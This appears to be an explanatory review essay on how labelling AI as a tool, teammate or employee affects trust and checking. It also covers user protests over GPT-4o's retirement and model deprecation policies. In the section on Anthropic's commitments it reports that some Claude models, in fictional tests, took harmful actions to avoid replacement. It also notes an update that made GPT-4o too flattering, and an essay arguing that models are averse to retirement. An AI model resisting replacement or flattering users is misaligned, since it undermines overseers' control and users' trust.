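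The third study, with 505 students and an AI newcomer, used the sharper contrast between "tool" and "teammate". This time the "teammate" label raised ratings of both agency and conscious experience. The researchers then estimated how much of the label's effect on three measures of acceptance came through perceived agency, and how much was a direct effect that neither perceived agency nor perceived experience explained.

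A path through agency has two steps. If a label raised agency ratings by 0.25 points, for instance, and each extra point of agency went with a rise of 0.40 in usefulness, the path would be worth 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10. (The two steps are invented, but the result matches the study's estimate for usefulness.) These are the estimates for all three measures, with the two parts added together:

| Measure of acceptance | Through agency | Direct effect | Sum of these two |
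|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | +0.10 | −0.27 | −0.17 |
| Ease of interaction | +0.09 | −0.42 | −0.33 |
| Intent to interact | +0.13 | −0.35 | −0.22 |

So "teammate" may have made the AI seem more capable, and therefore more useful, while also putting people off. The researchers suggest the word might make people worry about their jobs. Flathmann and colleagues had found in 2023 that it could make people uncomfortable.

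The last column leaves out the paths through conscious experience, so it doesn't show the label's total effect. For usefulness, that path would have to add 0.17 to bring the total to zero. The total was probably small for at least two of the three measures, which had no significant correlation with the label before the researchers accounted for mind perception. A company deciding what to call its software needs to know the total effect, because it can't choose only the path that helps.

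The split between the direct effect and the path through agency is also uncertain. The researchers randomly assigned the label but couldn't randomly assign how much agency people saw in the AI. Students who already liked AI may have rated it highly on both agency and usefulness, which would make the path through agency look larger than it is. The direct effect is the total effect minus this path, so overestimating the path would make the direct effect of "teammate" look more negative than it is. The negative direct effects also did not appear consistently across the three studies.

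Another weakness is that the researchers excluded nearly half the students in each experiment for inattention, including those who couldn't say who or what had joined the team. If one label made students more likely to fail these checks, the remaining groups would no longer be fully comparable.

The paper recommends "support" as a label that might bring some of the benefits of "teammate" without the risks. This is plausible, but neither experiment compared "support" with "tool", so the recommendation goes beyond the evidence.

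The study by Hoffmann and colleagues, in which the label did not change how people saw an AI's role, gives another reason not to treat "tool" and "teammate" as opposites. Participants rated the AI on a single scale from tool to teammate, and also on a separate scale for each role. The two separate ratings were only weakly correlated (−0.21), so someone who saw the AI as a very good tool could also see it as something of a teammate. Trust correlated with the teammate ratings (0.60) but not with the tool ratings (−0.01). Perhaps people don't need to trust a tool in the sense the questionnaire measured, which included believing that the AI was acting in their interests. Hoffmann and colleagues developed these hypotheses after finding that the label had little effect, so the pattern needs a new test.

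### What people do when they work with the AI

People who read only a short description of a partner have little other information to judge it by. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026), people played a game for real money with a partner described to some as a human and to others as an AI. The partner was the same computer program in both cases.

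Each group had three people and the program. In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared account. The game multiplied the total by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four. A player who put in 10 tokens created 15 for the group but got only 3.75 back, so each person did best by keeping everything while the others contributed.

The 236 participants contributed about the same under both labels. The estimated difference was 0.4 tokens, and the data ruled out a difference larger than 5 tokens in either direction. That is stronger evidence than failing to find an effect, though the researchers chose the 5-token limit after registering their plan. Participants' own contributions in the previous round, and those of the rest of their group, did predict how much they contributed.

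The label was unlikely to matter much in this game, however, because players saw only the group's total, never what the program had contributed. The program gave all its tokens every round in some groups and none in others, and even this made no significant difference to what people contributed. If players couldn't detect a partner that contributed nothing, they had little reason to treat it differently for being an AI. The labels were also "human" and "AI", whereas a company usually chooses between calling its AI a tool or a teammate. In a later survey, participants with the AI player described it as trustworthy and part of the team, but more of a tool than a teammate.

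In *Out of sync*, Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026) followed people's reactions for longer, studying 48 students in 17 teams who solved problems together in short weekly chats over five weeks. A language model called Alex Ivy joined every team and chose when to speak. In nine teams it questioned the group's ideas, for example when members agreed too quickly. In the other eight it encouraged quiet members and acknowledged overlooked contributions, but wasn't allowed to propose solutions.

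Students rated the encouraging version less helpful in every session the researchers analysed. Some called it a "yes-man" or an "annoying cheerleader". Yet students used words such as "teammate" more often when discussing it afterwards. So talking about an AI as a teammate is poor evidence that someone finds it useful.

Students' trust in AI before the course did not predict how helpful they found the AI Alex Ivy. They rated it more helpful in sessions where it said more. A label that raises trust on the first day might therefore not have a lasting effect. The study can't confirm this, because it varied what the AI did but not what the researchers called it.

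However, teams with the encouraging version viewed their own collaboration less favorably than the other teams did at first, and more favorably by the end. The AI may have gradually helped quiet members take part. But the teams that found it least helpful improved most, so they may instead have bonded over putting up with it. With only 17 teams, the researchers could not separate the two explanations.

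### Why trust, checking and adoption can move in different directions

Trusting AI software, using it more and checking its work each depend on something different, so a manager who wants staff to do all three may not achieve this by calling the software a "teammate".

Checking depends partly on who will answer for a mistake. In the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, managers with AI on the chart caught fewer errors in ALEX-3's work, but the label didn't make them significantly more confident about signing it off. Emma Wiles told Dunham that the managers didn't necessarily think the work was good and were "kicking it down the road". People can therefore check less without trusting more, because they see checking as somebody else's job. Conversely, an accountant who trusts an AI completely may still check every figure if her own name goes on the accounts.

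Willingness to adopt an AI depends on both the benefit and the harm people expect from it. Calling software a "teammate" may suggest that it is capable, but capable software is a greater threat to someone who fears losing their job. That person could be less willing to work with the AI even while trusting its competence more. Employees may also trust the software while distrusting the employer that introduced it. In the managers' survey, those whose leaders presented AI as a teammate or employee were more optimistic about it, but they also worried more about their jobs and had less trust in how their company would use it.

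Krass lists weaker trust and professional identity among the results of treating AI as an employee, but in the March draft these were correlations from the survey. Companies that use such language also differ in other ways, and some may already be planning cuts. When the researchers randomly assigned the label, it had no detectable effect on worries about job security. This offers only limited reassurance, because ALEX-3 was fictional and could not have taken anyone's job.

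The label didn't make managers in the experiment any keener to adopt AI either. About 90% of the tool group already wanted to use AI tools, which left little room for an increase. The label did make managers more comfortable with the idea of managing an AI employee, raising the share from 58% to 69%. A company could easily mistake this comfort for success, even though its managers would be no more eager to use AI and some might be catching fewer of its errors.

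The studies also differed in whom they tested and for how long. The students in the Human Factors experiments stated their intentions towards an AI they had only read about, while the managers had 20 minutes with work attributed to an AI. None of these experiments tracked whether people kept using the software.

### Judging function, experience and responsibility separately

*Beyond the Dichotomy of Tool vs. Teammate*, a paper ten researchers presented at a conference in London in November 2026, proposes replacing the choice between "tool" and "teammate" with three questions. RC Trust, a German research centre where two of the researchers work, explains the proposal in its article *Tool or Team-Mate?*. The functional question is what the system does and how independently it works. The experiential question is how people perceive and treat it. The normative question is what role it ought to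 have, including who remains accountable and how much control people keep.

Calling an AI system an employee suggests that it does an employee's work, that people see it as a colleague, and that it can be held responsible for its mistakes. These may not all be true of the same system, and the suggestion about responsibility is the most likely to mislead. ALEX-3 drafts budgets, which is a junior employee's work, and a manager may think of it as a colleague or as a fancy template. Neither the work it does nor the manager's view of it determines who should be responsible for a wrong figure in the budget.

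*From Tool to Agent* (2026) examined AI at work in healthcare, finance and management, and found that what workers needed from a system varied with who held authority and who was accountable. Clinicians could override an AI's suggestions as a normal part of their job, while workers in some management settings had to justify departing from the AI's recommendations. An employer could call either system an "assistant", so the label does not show how free workers are to reject a system's recommendations.

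The proposal is conceptual and offers no new data. The three questions are also harder to separate in practice. The managers in the experiment by Wiles and colleagues were responsible for the final documents regardless of who drafted them, yet some felt less responsible after reading that ALEX-3 was an employee. How people experience a system can change how they carry out a responsibility, even when the formal responsibility hasn't changed.

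Wiles and colleagues recommend that companies name a person accountable for each agent's work and set minimum standards for reviewing it. They didn't test this, but their experiment gives some reason to think it would help. The managers in the tool group had read that they used the tool themselves, which made the drafts partly their own. If that was why those managers checked more carefully when AI was on the chart, a company might get the same effect while keeping the name ALEX-3 by telling each manager, "You used ALEX-3 to write this."

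## People defending AI models from withdrawal, 2025 to 2026

The managers who checked ALEX-3's drafts spent 20 minutes with a fictional employee and had no reason to mind if it disappeared. Some users of the chatbot ChatGPT, however, had talked to the AI model GPT-4o for more than a year when its maker, OpenAI, withdrew it. Although GPT-4o had no physical body to rescue, thousands of people campaigned to keep it, and many of them called it a friend or a partner.

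### The two withdrawals of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, as Wu calculated in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o for most users. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company restored the model for paying customers.

The second withdrawal came with about two weeks' notice. In its announcement of 29 January, OpenAI (2026) explained that it had restored GPT-4o because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its "conversational style and warmth". Newer models now let users choose a friendlier tone, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure may understate demand, because OpenAI didn't say whether it had counted free users, who had been unable to choose GPT-4o since August.

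OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, and this time it did not reverse its decision when users protested. A petition to keep the model gathered more than 20,000 signatures, according to The Hans India's *Users mourn the loss of their ‘romantic’ companion*, which summarises Wired's reporting. Users in China, where ChatGPT is blocked and can be reached only with special software, wrote to OpenAI's investors, including Microsoft and SoftBank. Others threatened to cancel their subscriptions.

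凤凰网's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) reports that the campaign was still going in October. One long-standing supporter proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the numbers learned in training and needed to run it. He compared this to keeping a finished dish without asking for the recipe. Software developers could still pay to use some versions of GPT-4o, but that access ends on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

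### A lost tool or a lost companion

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and marked which of ten themes it contained. About 27% of the posts (402) expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% (192) expressed what Lai calls instrumental dependency, meaning reliance on a useful tool. Ninety-three posts expressed both, so 309 expressed only attachment and 99 expressed only dependency.

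One user whose chatbot persona was called Rui wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another had used the model as "my partner in my creative business" and said its sudden removal was a huge blow to that business. The second user's loss was practical, so readers can't tell from the word "partner" alone what kind of loss someone has suffered.

The 13% is a poor measure of how many people had lost a useful product. Lai counted feeling valued, confident and understood as an instrumental theme, though it sounds more like companionship. The published totals imply that at least 136 of the 192 posts were in the instrumental group only because of that theme. Only 55 posts, or 3.7%, were about productivity or automating tasks. But none of the ten themes covered complaints that GPT-5 wrote less well, so some practical complaints may be among the 59% of posts that matched no theme.

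These figures are also shares of posts, not people. The 1,482 posts came from 381 accounts, and the ten busiest accounts wrote 28% of them.

Wu studied many more people over a longer period, collecting 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to sort the posts into categories Wu had defined. It classified 22,879 posts as giving an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing its removal, with up to two reasons per post.

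| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| The model's way of talking or the quality of its answers | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider public value or ethics | 25% |
| Personalised help and a history of working together | 11% |

Relationships were the most common reason, but most posts that gave a reason didn't mention a relationship. The percentages are approximate. Wu has so far checked only the coding of reasons, by comparing one human coder's labels with the majority label from five AI models on 200 posts. For the relationship category, agreement was 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

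Company can itself be useful, so separating the tool from the companion may be partly a mistake. One user Lai quotes said the chatbot calmed them down during depression. Someone who loses a chatbot like that loses both help and a companion. In Wu's data, 63% of the posts that mentioned personalised help also mentioned trust or a relationship.

### Saving the model or keeping access to it

The protesters' demands give some idea of what they wanted to protect. Wu coded 27,560 posts as making a specific demand. Of these, 46% wanted OpenAI to explain or take responsibility for its decisions, and 42% wanted access to GPT-4o. Only 3.5% asked for long-term preservation or a way to run the model independently. Claims about rights and welfare appeared in 12%, but that category combines the welfare of AI, users and people in general.

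Most of these demands would have benefited the users themselves. If OpenAI had stored GPT-4o safely where nobody could talk to it, that might have satisfied someone who cared about the model for its own sake, but not someone who missed using it. The October proposal to publish the weights would both preserve the model and let people use it again, so either motive could explain support for it.

The protesters gave up little, as did the participants who signed a petition for the robot Charlie's sensor. Some put in real effort, though, and one account in Lai's sample posted 79 times in nine days. Cancelling a subscription means losing a service, but someone who dislikes the new model may not want to pay for it anyway, and threatening to cancel requires no sacrifice.

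People who talk about a model as if it were alive do not always want to protect it. Wu records that a member of OpenAI's technical staff called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and wrote, "I hope it dies soon."

### Other causes of the protests

Users chose for themselves whether to call GPT-4o a partner or a tool, often after months of conversation, rather than being randomly assigned a label. Mint's *OpenAI accused of ‘betrayal', sent ChatGPT cancellation warnings after GPT-4o shutdown* quotes one who wrote, "It’s not just a tool — it’s my creative partner." That user may have come to depend on the model before calling it a partner, just as some bomb-disposal teams named a robot only after using it for a while.

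GPT-4o's manner of speaking is another possible cause. In April 2025 OpenAI had to reverse an update that made the model too flattering and agreeable. Users described GPT-4o's successors as "cold" and "robotic", according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), which tested such complaints. OpenAI tried to address them by making later models warmer. Yet posts in Wu's data peaked in February 2026, when those models were already available. Perhaps the added warmth didn't replace what people missed, but the campaign had also had six months to organise.

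Some people may have objected mainly to losing a choice they had paid for. In Lai's sample, posts that mentioned a loss of choice were more likely than others to use the language of rights (27.7% compared with 14.9%), but not significantly more likely to use the language of grief or friendship. Part of the link with rights may come from the method, which searched for set phrases. "Removed without consent" counted as loss of choice and "consent" counted as rights language, so one phrase could count as both. Still, users have protested against unwanted changes to many online services that nobody regards as a friend.

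The protesters are also a small, self-selected group. People who liked GPT-4o but accepted its replacement, or who grieved in private, had little reason to use the hashtag. The posts show that some users became strongly attached to software, but not how common this is.

### How the makers describe their models

In its retirement announcement, OpenAI describes GPT-4o as a product with a pleasant personality. It mentions warmth, conversational style and how ChatGPT "feels to use", but never calls the model a partner or companion. The company hasn't always used such plain language. Wu notes that OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI later listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements.

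Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses more personal language. *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) says each model has "a unique character". *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* calls that model "sensitive" and "playful". In the update, Anthropic also says it hopes for "caring, collaborative, and high-trust relationships" with AI systems, although it is unsure whether these systems have any moral status. Neither document calls Claude a companion.

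The company whose announcement used the plainer language drew the larger protest. This is only weak evidence that official descriptions matter little, because the two companies' models, users and retirement plans differ in many other ways. Many users may never have read the documents.

### What Anthropic promises when it retires a model

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of models it uses heavily in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. It will also interview each model before retirement and record any preferences in its answers, without promising to act on them. In a trial run, Claude Sonnet 3.6's answers about its retirement were generally neutral but included a request for more support for users who had come to value particular models. Anthropic then published a guide to help users change models.

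Anthropic gives four reasons for these measures. Some users value particular models, and researchers want to study old ones. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models took harmful actions to avoid replacement, and the company hopes a gentler retirement process will make this less likely. Its most speculative reason is that retirement might matter to the models themselves.

Stored weights don't give users the access that many of the GPT-4o protesters wanted. In April 2026, IBTimes UK's *Redditors Who Believe They Are in Relationships With AI Launch Petition* described a campaign to stop the expected retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although Anthropic had promised to preserve its models. Anthropic says the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to the number of models. It made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026 but kept available to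 paying users. It also began publishing weekly essays by the model, after the model's interview answers expressed interest in sharing its "musings". Anthropic hasn't promised the same for other models.

The Decoder complains in *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* that such gestures make it hard to tell philosophical caution from marketing. Both motives are plausible, since Anthropic chose a model it says many users love.

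Others think the companies do too little. *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Starlight, 2026), an essay for the research group Anima Labs, argues that many models, especially older Claude models, are strongly averse to their own retirement and that retiring them is disrespectful. The essay clearly defends models partly for their own sake. But a model's statements about its retirement are uncertain evidence of what it wants, if it wants anything. Anthropic warns that context can bias the answers models give in its interviews.

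### Experiments on concern for AI software

Having no body probably reduces people's concern for software. Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024), in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, asked 1,163 people to judge descriptions of AI systems that varied in 11 features at once. All 11 made people think it more wrong to harm the AI. The two with the largest effects were a humanlike body and prosociality, which includes helpful and considerate behaviour. A warm chatbot can show plenty of prosociality without a body.

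Pauketat and colleagues ran four experiments in which a total of 2,702 people read about an AI described as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Describing it as sentient raised moral concern more than describing it as autonomous did. However, they measured concern for AI in general, so the result doesn't show that participants would have objected to deleting the particular AI they had read about. Like the stories in Nijssen's experiments, the descriptions also gave readers more information than a label would.

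Chen, Kim and colleagues came closer to testing the label's effect in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025). They randomly assigned 470 Americans to watch a five-minute video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch no video. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who saw the companion video rated the models' emotional capacities at 2.15, compared with 1.62 for everyone else. The difference is clear, but both averages are near the bottom of the scale. People who saw the companion video also trusted the models' answers less than those who saw the tool video (4.31 against 4.77).

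Nine months later, the researchers repeated the experiment with 604 new participants, who also answered factual questions with help from an AI. The companion video again led people to credit language models with more of a mind, but it didn't make them rely on the AI significantly more. Participants gave the same answer as the AI 76.6% of the time after the companion video and 74.4% after the tool video.

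Chen and colleagues didn't measure moral concern, but *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) found that, across a range of AI systems, concern for an AI was more than twice as strongly associated with its perceived ability to feel as with its perceived agency. A companion label might therefore increase concern by making software seem more able to feel. The increase would probably be small if most people still doubt that software feels anything.

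People may hesitate to hurt an AI even when they doubt it can suffer. In *Moral Concern for AI*, 498 Americans played a three-round game with GPT-4o, the model that users later campaigned to save. In each round they could "harm" the AI for a small bonus, after which it vividly described its suffering, or leave it alone and receive its thanks. Most were sceptical that an AI can suffer, yet on average participants harmed it in 1.4 of the 3 rounds.

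Participants gave up a little real money to spare the AI, but they may have done so to avoid reading a vivid description of suffering. Someone who feels no concern for the AI might still give up a small bonus to avoid that unpleasant experience. This would also fit the finding that participants became less willing to harm the AI in later rounds, after some of them had seen what happened. The researchers could test this explanation by telling participants that the AI would suffer but that they would never see its response.

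None of these experiments gave people months with a model and then threatened to remove it. A company launching a chatbot could introduce it to randomly chosen users as a companion and to the rest as an assistant, while keeping its behaviour the same. When retiring it, the company could offer each user, for a small fee, either continued access or a guarantee to store the model where nobody could use it. If the companion group paid more for access, the label would have made the product more valuable to them. If they also paid more for storage, they would be protecting the model itself. Such a trial would need careful limits, because it would deliberately encourage some people to grow attached to software that the company planned to withdraw.
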